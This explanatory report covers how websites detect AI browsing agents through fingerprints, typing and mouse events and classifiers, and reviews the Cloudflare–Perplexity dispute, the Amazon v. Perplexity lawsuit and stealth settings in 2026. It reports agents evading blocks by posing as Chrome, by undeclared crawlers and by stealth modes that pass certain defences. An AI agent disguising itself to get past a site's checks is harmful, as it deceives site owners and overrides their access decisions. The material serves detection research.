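Cloudflare blocked 61 visits before they reached the researchers' servers, three more timed out, and two had no matching network packets. Of the remaining 1,383 visits, AI agents made just over a thousand. The researchers made the human visits themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on the same two Linux laptops that ran the local tools.

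### Scoring a distinctive value

Fayolle and colleagues scored how well each value identified a tool. For an attribute such as screen size, a value such as 1280 by 960, and a tool such as ChatGPT Agent, they calculated:

- Intra = the share of the tool's visits that had the value
- Inter = 1 − the share of all other tools' visits that had it
- V = Intra × Inter
- A = the sum of V over every value of the attribute

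Every ChatGPT Agent visit reported a screen of 1280 by 960, so Intra was 1. No other tool reported that size, so Inter was 1 − 0 = 1. V was therefore 1 × 1 = 1, the maximum. A was also 1 because there was only one value to add.

A value is less distinctive when several tools share it, as with the number of processor cores. Claude for Chrome always reported eight cores because the laptops it ran on had eight, but about 64% of the other visits also reported eight, so V was 1 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.36.

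When a tool alternates between values, the A score reflects how recognisable the tool is overall better than the V of any single value. Skyvern had one JA4 on new connections and another on resumed ones. The first appeared in 52% of its visits but also in other tools' visits, and its V was 0.45. The second appeared in the remaining 48% and in no other tool's visits, so its V was 0.48. Adding the two gave Skyvern an A score of 0.93.

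An attribute can have a high A score without separating an agent from people. Claude for Chrome scored 0.86 for JA4, even though all three of its JA4 codes also appeared when the authors used Chrome themselves. The formula pools all other visits, only 40 of which were human. Even if all 40 human visits, and no others, had shared a value with Claude for Chrome, Inter would still have been about 0.97.

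A fingerprint that only one tool produces in this dataset may still be common on the web. In 98% of its visits, the cloud version of Browser Use had the JA4 `t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862`, which no other tool in the study produced. Bocharov and Martinetti had given the same code in 2024 for ordinary Chrome on Linux. If the boot shop used this code to detect Browser Use, it would also flag any customers whose versions of Chrome still send it.

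### Classifying the visits

The researchers next trained classifiers to identify which tool, or whether a person, was behind each visit. They left out the simple scrapers, trained on 80% of the remaining 1,370 visits and tested on the other 20%. They repeated this ten times with different random splits. Three types of classifier performed similarly, and the table gives the results for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The last column shows the accuracy as a number of errors in a test set of 274 visits.

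| Information used | Accuracy | F1 score | Errors in 274 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address and network owner | 0.596 | 0.540 | About 111 |
| TLS handshake (JA4) | 0.454 | 0.415 | About 150 |
| IP and TLS together | 0.806 | 0.791 | About 53 |
| Browser properties, including headers | 0.931 | 0.931 | About 19 |
| All of these | 0.993 | 0.993 | About 2 |

The IP address distinguished agents poorly because all the local tools used the researchers' own connections, and JA4 did poorly because many of them used the same browser. Together, the two classified every cloud agent correctly but still confused the local ones. Browser properties separated nearly all the agents, but not two modes of Browser Use's cloud service, one of them a stealth mode.

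The accuracy of 0.993 is strong evidence that these tools differed in this experiment, but it is not a reliable guide to how often such a classifier would mistake customers for agents. A typical test set contained only about eight human visits. Even if the classifier had correctly recognised 40 randomly chosen people, its real false-positive rate could still have been around 7%. The 40 actual visits were less informative than a random sample because a few researchers made them on two laptops.

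Some of the differences between people and agents may also have come from the setup. About half of the human visits used Firefox, but none of the AI agents did. The most distinctive screen size among the human visits was 2560 by 1440, while Claude for Chrome reported 1920 by 1080 on the same pair of laptops. A classifier could learn to associate larger monitors with people. The random splits would not reveal this mistake, because the same laptops and monitors appeared in both the training and test data.

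Wang and colleagues had 56 people use their own computers and got a lower F1 score, 0.82, from browser properties alone. Their classifier mostly mistook one local agent for another that had run on the same machine. Fayolle and colleagues also recorded permissions, which may have helped them tell such agents apart.

Both teams' classifiers could assign traffic only to the tools they had been trained on, so neither could have identified a new agent. Fayolle and colleagues also applied theirs to uninvited visitors over about three months and found no clear match with any of the six agents. Those visitors were mostly crawlers and security scanners, as expected on an unadvertised site with nothing to buy.

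### Why cloud agents are easier to identify

A company that runs its agent in the cloud normally starts every session from a similar machine image, so thousands of customers' visits can share the same odd details. ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome show the contrast with local agents:

| Detail | ChatGPT Agent | Claude for Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Cloudflare's | The authors' own |
| JA4 | Found in no other tool | Same codes as the authors' Chrome |
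| Browser in the user-agent string | Chrome 141 on a Mac | Chrome 144 on Linux, like the authors' |
| Screen | 1280 × 960 | 1920 × 1080 |
| Processor cores | 13 | 8, like the authors' |
| Cookies | Its own, often reused | Some shared with the authors |

Wang and colleagues also found a 1280 by 960 screen and 13 cores for ChatGPT Agent, so these values were not specific to one test site. But in their tests, the agent sometimes reported a Mac and sometimes Linux, and it produced seven browser fingerprints in all. A rule based on screen size and core count would have been better than one that required the whole fingerprint to match exactly.

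The boot shop could add that rule to its analytics tag. The tag can't read the signature that ChatGPT's cloud browser sends, but it can read the screen size and number of cores. The shop could test the rule on the signed sessions in its server log. If the rule flagged 57 of October's 60 signed sessions, its sensitivity for that product would be 95%. The shop would need to retest the rule regularly, because OpenAI could change the screen size and number of cores by altering the machine image.

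The rule would not identify Claude for Chrome, because its hardware details vary from customer to customer. The shop also could not use the rule, or a shared signature, to tell whether one customer or fifty had sent ChatGPT.

### Privacy and legal limits

Details that identify an agent's software can also help identify a person's computer. The combination of fonts, screen size and settings can be nearly unique, and deleting cookies doesn't change it. The 56 participants in the study by Wang and colleagues produced 57 different browser fingerprints, although the most common one accounted for an eighth of the human data.

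Detecting bots requires less information than tracking people because, as Venugopalan and colleagues point out, a bot detector only has to decide whether a visit is automated, not recognise an individual. In their results, the checks that followed a browser over time added only about one percentage point to either product's detection rate. The shop could therefore check each visit, save the verdict and delete the raw details without losing much accuracy. However, it could not reclassify old visits if somebody later identified a new agent's fingerprint, a problem Wikimedia also faced after deleting its detailed data.

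Tracking a browser by its cookie is unreliable because a bot can delete the cookie. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest that identifiers based on tiny physical differences between devices would be much harder to escape. They acknowledge the threat to privacy, which arises because ordinary users could not escape those identifiers either.

The rules also misclassify people who protect their privacy more often than other visitors. They flagged all of the Tor visits and some from Brave, a browser that varies the processor and memory details it reports. Venugopalan and colleagues propose giving these visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. That may be reasonable for a security system, but an analytics tool that runs silently can't use a CAPTCHA to correct its count.

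Ivie and colleagues, writing for the Media Rating Council, call privacy rules "hard and fast requirements". A measurement company may leave out details that a country's law forbids it to collect, but it must document each country's legal limits. The council's audits do not directly assess privacy compliance, so accreditation does not show that a company's fingerprinting is lawful.

Hashing the data also leaves the legal question open. A hashed cookie still singles out one user, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lists online identifiers among the things that can make a person identifiable. APNIC's article is therefore too simple when it says that a site can follow a user through a hash of their cookie and keep its logs GDPR-compliant.

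Legal differences can also distort comparisons between countries. If a company is allowed to read processor details in one country but not in another, it could count a cloud agent in the first and fail to recognise the same agent in the second.

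## Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

An agent running in a customer's own Chrome has the customer's screen, processor and cookies, but it normally fills in forms and presses buttons with software commands instead of a keyboard and mouse. A script in the page can often record the difference. This method works only on visitors that run the script, so it applies to browsing agents but not to fetchers or most crawlers.

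### What a page can record

A browser reports a visitor's actions to the page's scripts as events, each with a time.

| Event | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| `keydown`, `keyup` | A key goes down or comes back up |
| `input` | The content of a field changes, usually once per typed character |
| `change` | The visitor alters a text field and then leaves it |
| `paste` | Text arrives by pasting |
| `scroll`, `scrollend` | The page moves, then stops |
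| `mousemove` | The pointer changes position |
| `mousedown`, `mouseup`, `click` | A mouse button goes down, comes up and completes a click |

Suppose a customer types "42" into the boot shop's size box. The 4 key goes down at 0 milliseconds (ms) and comes up at 95 ms, and the 2 key goes down at 215 ms and comes up at 305 ms. The hold latencies, or how long each key stays down, are 95 and 90 ms. The inter-key latency, from releasing one key to pressing the next, is 120 ms. A classifier uses summaries of these delays over a whole session, such as the mean, median and range. If an agent pastes "42" instead, the page may record a `paste` event and no key presses.

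Mouse features describe the shape of the pointer's path. One of them, the angle of curvature, is the angle at the middle of three successive pointer positions. A straight path gives 180 degrees every time, while a person's hand moves the pointer along a bending path, so the angles vary widely. The angle can't be measured when the pointer jumps straight to a button, because there is no path.

Researchers who run online surveys use similar records to spot participants who hand the work to an AI system. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) suggests also logging where the cursor pauses and when a participant switches windows. It notes that basic bots move the mouse in unnaturally straight lines, but newer models already add small variations.

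Dehling, Koch and colleagues point out in *You Are as You Type* that browsers limit the accuracy of event times to protect privacy. Rounding is unlikely to hide the difference between a delay of 1 ms and one of 120 ms, but it could blur the smaller differences between agents.

### The FP-Agent experiment

The fullest test of these features on AI agents is FP-Agent, a study and classifier by Wang and colleagues. They ran 1,000 trials each of ChatGPT Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern, divided equally among three tasks. One was to fill in a long flight-booking form with a date picker and drop-down menus. Another was to search a shop for keyboards, filter for those under $50 and put the first three in the basket. The third was to read a forum thread about chatbots and post a summary.

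For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task three times on their own computers. Wang and colleagues report 546 human sessions, more than the 504 this schedule would produce. Every agent trial had its own copy of the site at a random address, and the students had separate copies too, so the researchers knew who or what had produced each session.

They calculated 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from each session. Of the behavioural features, 24 described the mouse, 16 typing and 10 scrolling. If a session lacked the events needed for a feature, they set that feature to −1, so the classifier could learn from missing behaviour, such as clicks with no mouse path.

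### How the agents behaved

Agents entered text in several ways, none of which looked much like a student typing. The table gives mean delays.

| Visitor | How it entered text | Between keys | Key held for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Triggered a paste event from software | None recorded | None recorded |
| Comet | Same, after pressing Ctrl+A on Windows | None recorded | 3.0 ms |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pressed Ctrl+V | None recorded | 66.6 ms |
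| Claude for Chrome | Filled the field directly, or typed if told to | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Skyvern | Filled in long text, then typed the last 20 characters | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Students | Typed | 120.4 ms | 97.5 ms |

At these average speeds, a 200-character forum post would take a student about 44 seconds, Manus 11 seconds and Browser Use 3 seconds. The students' delays also varied far more than any typing agent's, and students often pressed the next key before releasing the previous one.

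Some agents had quirks that could help identify them. Even when ChatGPT Agent reported that it was running on a Mac, it pasted with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut, instead of Cmd+V. When booking a flight, Browser Use triggered about twice as many `change` events as other agents because it clears each field before filling it.

An agent's source code doesn't reliably predict what a page will record. Browser Use's code sets a wait of 18 ms between keys and a hold of 1 ms on each, but the test site recorded waits of about 5 ms and holds of about 10 ms. Wang and colleagues think the browser stored the events and processed them in bursts. If so, a slower computer could produce different figures for the same agent.

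The user's instructions can also change how an agent enters text. The forum prompt told agents to type their reply and not paste it, and only Claude changed its method in response, from filling the field to pressing keys. A classifier that had learned only Claude's usual method might not recognise a Claude session in which the user had asked it to type.

Deleting text is weak evidence that a user is human, because Manus and Skyvern pressed backspace or delete about as often as the students did. Manus did so before filling a field, probably to clear it, while Skyvern repeatedly typed a phrase, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning.

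All the agents scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus usually jumped straight to the part of the page they needed, which suggests that they were reading the page's code. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved down in several short bursts, as if examining a screenshot after each one, and Browser Use did some of both. Students generally scrolled farther and for longer than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both measures, so a rule that treated long scrolls as human would have missed it.

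The clearest difference was in mouse movement. When an agent clicked, the page recorded a single `mousemove` at the target, immediately followed by the button press and release. Wang and colleagues found no continuous movement between clicks for any of the seven agents.

*Whose Agent Are You?* partly complicates that finding. In one of its test scenarios, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each moved the mouse more than 150 pixels in total, and Skyvern's mouse activity resembled a person's. The first three agents could still have moved the mouse in jumps, since two jumps of 80 pixels would exceed 150. Skyvern's result is harder to reconcile with FP-Agent, and may reflect a different version or task.

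### How well the classifier worked

Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest, roughly 1,500 sessions, of which about 110 were human. The classifier assigned each session one of eight labels, seven for agents and one for people. They then repeated the test with one task left out of the training data. The table gives F1 scores.

| Features used | All tasks in training | Forum unseen | Shopping unseen | Flight booking unseen |
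|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With all three tasks in training, the behavioural score corresponds to about one mistake in the whole test set. The drop on unseen tasks shows how much of that accuracy depended on training on the same task. A form with twelve fields produces many more `input` and `change` events than a product search, whether a person or an agent fills it in. A classifier trained on the boot shop's checkout might therefore do badly on the shop's returns form.

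The combined score held up much better, but the test was easier than it looks. Browser features don't depend on the task, and the local agents ran on the same few laboratory computers throughout, so the classifier was tested on a new task but on computers already in its training data. If a customer ran Claude for Chrome on a different laptop, the classifier would have to rely mainly on behaviour. The range of 0.63 to 0.80 is therefore probably the better guide to its performance on local agents at an unfamiliar site.

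Even that range understates how well behaviour might separate agents from people. The F1 score averages over all eight labels, so mistaking Comet for Atlas lowers it as much as mistaking Comet for a student. The first mistake doesn't matter to an owner who only wants to detect agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap between agents and people may extend to agents outside the study. However, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that their released classifier judged disguised agent sessions to be human.

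All 56 human participants were students at one university, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't represent the full range of human behaviour. Each student contributed several sessions, and the researchers don't report whether they kept each student's sessions together when they split the data for training and testing. If they didn't, the classifier was partly recognising students from its training data. Even perfect results on 110 sessions from 110 different people would be consistent with a false-positive rate of nearly 3%, which matters a great deal when agents are rare among visitors.

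Behavioural data also takes time to accumulate. Wang and colleagues cut the sessions off at intervals from five seconds to three minutes after the first event. The behavioural score levelled off after about three minutes and the combined score after about one. Agents typically finished a task within three minutes, so a site that waited for the best behavioural score would often get it after the agent had left. That is too late to show the agent a different page, but soon enough for a monthly report. Very short visits are a problem for both purposes, because an agent that opens the boot shop's delivery page, reads the price and leaves may produce no typing, scrolling or clicks.

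### Two features and the automation software

A classifier may need far fewer than 50 behavioural features. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Osswald and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through the automation tool Playwright. The smallest set of features that still found every agent in the test had only two, the number of mouse-movement events per second and the variation in click length. Playwright sends few movement events, and its clicks all last almost exactly the same time. With these two features, the classifier flagged no people or other bots in the test as agents.

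Choudhary and colleagues had expected agents to be detectable because they would pause while the model reasoned and then act in a burst. Four of the original features measured such pauses, but removing all four did not reduce sensitivity, because the classifier was detecting Playwright.

Playwright also runs ordinary scripts that have no AI in them. If the boot shop used one each night to test its checkout, the script would presumably send the same sparse mouse events and uniform clicks, and the classifier might count it as an AI agent. The experiment could not settle this, because the team simulated its bot sessions from statistical distributions instead of recording real scripts.

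The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse. These sessions contained no typing or scrolling, so Choudhary and colleagues repeated the test without typing and scrolling features, and the classifier still found every agent. This rules out the possibility that the classifier had simply learned to label anyone who typed as an agent. The test doesn't show how the classifier would label people who never use a mouse, because the dataset included none.

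In the search for a minimal set of features, a classifier using only the straightness of the cursor's path detected 100% of agents because it labeled every visitor an agent, including all the people. A vendor's claim to detect every agent therefore means little without the false-positive rate.

### Comparison with Cloudflare's free controls

Wang and colleagues also switched on two of Cloudflare's free controls and had each agent attempt the tasks again. AI Crawl Control lets a site owner block particular AI bots, and Block AI Bots is a single switch for all AI crawlers. FP-Agent had recognised all seven agents, but Cloudflare's controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six completed the tasks.

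Manus was probably the easiest to stop, because it is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and appears to identify itself. During the tests of Claude and Comet, Cloudflare also blocked some requests labelled ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User. These came from the two companies' servers, while the agents kept working in the local browser. A site owner who saw ClaudeBot in the list of blocked requests could easily conclude, wrongly, that Cloudflare had stopped Claude.

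The comparison favours FP-Agent. Its classifier had trained on the same seven agents doing the same tasks on the same site, while Cloudflare's controls have to work on millions of sites and mostly target bots that declare themselves. The test also measured blocking, not detection. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests and Cloudflare checks those signatures, so Cloudflare may well have recognised the agent and let it through.

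Wang and colleagues name Cloudflare's Bot Management, HUMAN's Agentic Trust and DataDome's Agent Trust as commercial defences but tested none of them, so the result does not cover paid products. They do not mention Bot Fight Mode, a separate Cloudflare control. Cloudflare warns that Bot Fight Mode can block legitimate traffic, and publishes instructions for dealing with this in *Handle False Positives from Bot Fight Mode or Super Bot Fight Mode*.

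### People whose input resembles an agent's

A tap on a phone screen can produce nearly the same mouse events as an agent's click. Under W3C's *Touch Events*, a web standard, a browser that interprets a tap as a click should send `mousemove`, `mousedown`, `mouseup` and `click`, in that order, at the place where the finger lifted. FP-Agent found nearly the same sequence for all seven agents. A site that recorded only mouse events could therefore mistake many of its phone visitors for software. It can avoid this by also recording `touchstart`, which the browser must send before the mouse events. Wang and colleagues do not include `touchstart` in the events they list for their tasks.

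People also let software fill in forms. The web developer Paul Kinlan found that when a browser completes a field automatically, the page receives an `input` event without any key events, much as it does when an agent fills the field. In *Help with chrome extension sending keyup events to unrelated inputs*, on 1Password's support forum, jpaddle reported that the password manager's extension sent a `keyup` event to every field on a page when the user clicked the login button, even though no key had been pressed. FP-Agent has a feature for a `keyup` without a matching `keydown`, but its classifier did not use it.

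Pasting is an even riskier signal to rely on, because customers routinely paste discount codes and addresses. The presence of a paste event was the most important behavioural feature in FP-Agent's combined classifier, but a classifier can weigh a paste against other evidence, which a fixed rule can't do. *A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics* (2025) proposes a test that labels a visitor a bot for pasting the answer, even if the answer is correct.

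Some people can't use a mouse or see the pointer. Many blind people use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud and lets them move through it by keyboard. According to Level Access' *How Windows Screen Readers Work on the Web*, the screen reader intercepts navigation keys in its document mode, so the page may never receive them. The accessibility specialist Jonathan Avila explained on a mailing list that when the user presses Enter on a button in this mode, the page gets a `click` event with no key press or `mousedown`. A blind customer could therefore order boots with no mouse path and hardly any recorded key presses outside the form fields.

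Some evidence suggests that detectors treat keyboard users as suspicious. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021) reports widespread observations that Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which originally asked most people only to tick a box, had begun giving keyboard users a traditional CAPTCHA. W3C's own tests on Google's demonstration page were generally successful, so the problem was not universal, and the document gives no figure for how often it occurred.

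No published study appears to have measured how often an agent detector misclassifies people who use assistive technology. FP-Agent's near-perfect scores don't show this, because Wang and colleagues don't report whether any of the students used such technology. An overall false-positive rate could also be low even if the detector often misclassified these users. Suppose 9,800 of the boot shop's October sessions came from people, 100 of whom used a screen reader or only a keyboard, and a classifier flagged 40 of those 100 and nobody else. Its false-positive rate would be 0.4% overall but 40% for that group. A site could measure the group's rate by recruiting people who use these tools and reporting their results separately.

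The harm depends on what the site does with the flag. In an analytics report, the 40 customers would be counted as agents instead of humans, and neither they nor the shop would notice. In a security system, a flag often leads to a CAPTCHA. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) cites a 2023–24 survey in which screen-reader users ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic item on the web. According to New Zealand Government guidance, reCAPTCHA v2 gives visitors a picture or sound test if their behaviour seems suspicious, which shuts out people who are deaf-blind.

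Some ad blockers cause a different kind of error by stopping the detection script from running. Castle's *How bot detection misfires on non-mainstream browsers and privacy tools* describes how a detector then can't observe what the visitor does. The sensible label for such a session is "unknown", as in the Media Rating Council's decision rate. Entering −1 for every behavioural feature and classifying the session anyway could cause people with ad blockers to be counted as agents.

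Recording visitors' behaviour reduces their privacy even when the filter classifies them correctly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, reports that typing and mouse movements can reliably distinguish individual users. It estimates that touch gestures on a phone carry roughly 20 bits of information, enough in principle to pick out one person in a million. As with browser details, a shop that only wants to count agents could delete the raw record after classifying the visitor.

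The same events can also reveal that a user has a disability. A Mozilla bug report describes a demonstration page that recognised users of the NVDA screen reader in Firefox as soon as they pressed a button. One proposed fix was for Firefox to imitate an unsteady hand when a screen reader clicks. That would protect blind users from being singled out, but a slightly shaky click would no longer show that somebody was holding a mouse.

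## Agents that look like human visitors

Software can look like a human visitor even if nobody set it up to deceive. People often use "evasion" for three different situations: software that doesn't declare itself, an agent that shares a person's browser, and software that somebody has disguised.

xAI's fetcher, which sends an ordinary browser's user-agent string but never requests the page's scripts, is an example of undeclared software. An undeclared browsing agent on a rented server may still arrive from a data centre, with a screen size or TLS handshake that few customers share.

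Claude for Chrome resembles a customer because it works in the customer's browser. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay on browsers that act for their users, explains that the resemblance depends on how much of the user's stored data, including cookies and passwords, the agent shares. An agent that shares none of it is effectively on another machine. When the agent shares all of it, which it must do to place an order from the user's account, the website is in effect dealing with the user.

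Disguised software reports false details or hides where it comes from. Google and Reddit are suing SerpApi, a company that sells data scraped from search engines. Educated Guesswork quotes allegations that SerpApi advises customers to use false user-agent strings, change IP addresses, and use proxies that make their traffic look like ordinary users'.

| Check | Undeclared software on a server | Agent in the customer's browser | Disguised software |
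|---|---|---|---|
| List of bot names | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Data-centre addresses | Usually catches it | Misses it | Misses it on home connections |
| Session rules | Catch bulk reading, miss a short task | Usually miss it | Miss it if it spreads out its visits |
| Connection and browser fingerprints | Often catch it | Often miss it | Catch it if the details conflict |
| Typing and mouse movement | Can catch it if it operates a browser | Can catch it | Depends on how well it imitates people |

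One product can fit more than one column. An agent may run in a customer's browser, send no name of its own, and contain changes meant to get past a particular block.

A home connection doesn't prove that the user asked for the visit. Educated Guesswork points out that the maker of an AI browser could in principle send it instructions unrelated to the user's requests. The website would receive the same cookies from the same IP address as it would for a visit the user had requested.

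### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of deliberately disguising its crawlers. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe complaints from Cloudflare's customers. The customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked its two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, but Perplexity could still read their pages.

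Cloudflare ran a test to find out how:

1. It bought new domains, which no search engine had indexed, and made sure that nobody could easily discover them.
2. It gave each site a robots.txt file that barred all automated visitors, and added rules to block Perplexity's declared bots.
3. It asked Perplexity questions about the sites and examined the requests that arrived.

Perplexity's answers contained details from the pages. Cloudflare had received requests under Perplexity's declared name. After it blocked those, it received others with the user-agent string of Chrome 124 on a Mac. These came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, and the addresses and networks kept changing.

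When Cloudflare blocked the Chrome requests too, Perplexity's answers became less specific and drew on other websites. This is good evidence that the requests had been supplying Perplexity with the pages, because an unnoticed copy of the text would still have been available after the block.

Corral and colleagues also tried ChatGPT. Its fetcher stopped after reading a restriction in robots.txt. When they removed the restriction and showed the fetcher a block page instead, it stopped again, and no other visitor followed.

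Cloudflare then used network signals and machine learning to fingerprint the undeclared crawler across its network. It estimated that the crawler made 3–6 million requests a day to tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20–25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. On those figures, 11–23% of the combined traffic was undeclared.

Perplexity disputed the attribution. According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, the company replied that Cloudflare had either wanted publicity or mistaken traffic from Browserbase, which rents out remote browsers, for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If those were its only undeclared requests, they would make up about 0.2% of the traffic, and Cloudflare's estimate would be more than 60 times too high.

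Perplexity's reply challenges the estimate more seriously than the test. Many companies rent Browserbase's browsers, so a browser fingerprint could match traffic from all of them, and Cloudflare did not publish the fingerprint for others to check. But traffic from Browserbase's other customers can't explain why Perplexity knew what was on the new domains, or why its answers got worse after the second block.

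Perplexity also objected to the word "crawler". Search Engine Land's *AI search fight* reports the company's argument that these were real-time fetches, like those of a browser or an email program. Montti, writing for Search Engine Journal, reports its complaint that Cloudflare can't distinguish helpful assistants from malicious scrapers. Perplexity may well be right that a person's question prompted the requests, since Cloudflare's staff had asked questions. But a user-triggered fetch can be disguised or undisguised. ChatGPT's fetcher also works on request, and it stopped when Cloudflare refused it.

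Cloudflare's bot-management product scored all the undeclared requests that Cloudflare knew about as automated, and none passed its challenges. Cloudflare sells that product, and the result can't include requests it didn't notice. The dispute was over whose requests they were and how many there were, and a site owner with only a server log would have had less evidence than Cloudflare on both points.

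### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Perplexity's Comet browser is harder to classify because its agent runs on the customer's own computer. In early August 2025, Amazon noticed the agent shopping in its store and asked Perplexity to identify it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August to keep the agent out of customers' accounts, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to get past it.

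In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) told Perplexity to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and to identify the agent whenever it acted in Amazon's store. Amazon sued four days later, on 4 November, and alleged in its complaint that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer".

The Chrome string is weak evidence of disguise. Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Educated Guesswork notes that Vivaldi and Brave, two other Chromium browsers, often send Chrome's string too. They do so because many websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. The August update would be much stronger evidence if Amazon has described it correctly, because it followed a specific block.

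Perplexity argues that its agent acts for the user. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* reports the company's argument that such agents are "distinct from crawlers, scrapers, or bots" and have the user's permission. Amazon replies that an agent acting for a customer should still identify itself as one.

Perplexity also had a practical reason not to declare the agent. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), it declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Other companies that expect to be blocked have the same incentive, so a count of declared agents will tend to miss theirs.

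*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Comet agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the browser to carry out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so Amazon can't find the agent by looking for Perplexity's addresses in its logs. Amazon still recognised Comet, at least before the August update, but the letter does not explain how.

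Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. The courts had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer was accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's lawyer argued that it must be Perplexity, because the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity's servers. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could instead ship a smaller model that runs on the customer's computer. Amazon would receive requests from the same browser in both cases.

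The district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues, on 9 March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court found Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order eight days after it was issued, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and overturned it on 4 August.

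The appeals court held that the agent is a tool and that the customer is the one accessing Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as limiting their decision to the meaning of "access" in this law, on the facts before them. The decision does not settle whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers.

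On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona of the legal site FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid to keep Comet out. As of September, the August ruling stood and the lawsuit itself was undecided.

This one ruling treats the visiting agent as legally the customer's. A measurement company would still have to decide whether to count the visit as human. It would also need some way to recognise Comet, since the ruling does not require the agent to identify itself.

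### How evasive bots fared in 2023

Websites had to deal with disguised bots before AI agents could shop. In late 2023, Venugopalan and colleagues bought fake visits from 20 services that advertised them as realistic and undetectable. They gave each seller a web address containing a different random string and ignored all requests without one, so they knew which seller had sent each request and could be confident that none came from ordinary visitors.

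Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, evaluated every request. The table shows the share of requests each one missed, for all the traffic and for four of the sellers.

| Source of the traffic | Requests | Missed by DataDome | Missed by BotD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 sellers | 507,080 | 44.6% | 52.9% |
| Largest seller | 121,500 | 44.0% | 71.6% |
| Third largest | 54,746 | 74.9% | 10.3% |
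| Sixteenth largest | 4,174 | 4.5% | 0.02% |
| Smallest | 382 | 97.1% | 97.1% |

DataDome advertised 99% accuracy and BotD 99.5%. Those figures could be true of ordinary traffic, in which most visitors are real people or simple bots, but they did not predict the services' accuracy on traffic whose sellers were trying to avoid detection.

The detectors also missed different bots. A site that ran both, and treated a request as automated if either flagged it, would have missed at most 10.3% of the third-largest seller's requests, whereas DataDome alone missed three-quarters of them. Running both would hardly have helped detect the smallest seller's requests.

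About 48% of the addresses on a commercial block list still got requests past DataDome, and 69% got requests past BotD, so clean addresses were not the main reason for the misses. Venugopalan and colleagues then trained a model to predict from a request's fingerprint whether a detector would miss it. The model was right 97.7% of the time for BotD and 81.7% for DataDome, so particular browser details were closely associated with getting through.

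The false details also exposed many of the bots by contradicting one another, as with the impossible iPhone screen sizes. Rules against such contradictions caught 48% of the requests that DataDome had missed and 45% of those that BotD had missed. The remaining requests either had consistent details or contained contradictions that the rules didn't cover.

These bots could inflate advertising counts by loading a page and leaving. An AI agent that has to choose a size and fill in a delivery address gives a site more behaviour to examine.

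### Stealth settings in 2026

Some AI agents now have a stealth setting meant to hide signs of automation. Fayolle and colleagues tested the settings of two, Crawl4AI and Browser Use, on their protected test sites. The table shows which defences each version passed. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile assess a browser in the background. The fourth column covers Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots together, and the last column adds Turnstile, robots.txt and a user-agent filter to those two.

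| Agent and setting | reCAPTCHA v3 | Turnstile | Cloudflare's bot controls | Combined defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl4AI, default | Passed | Passed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Crawl4AI, "stealth" | Blocked | Blocked | Passed | Blocked |
| Crawl4AI, "undetected" | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Passed |
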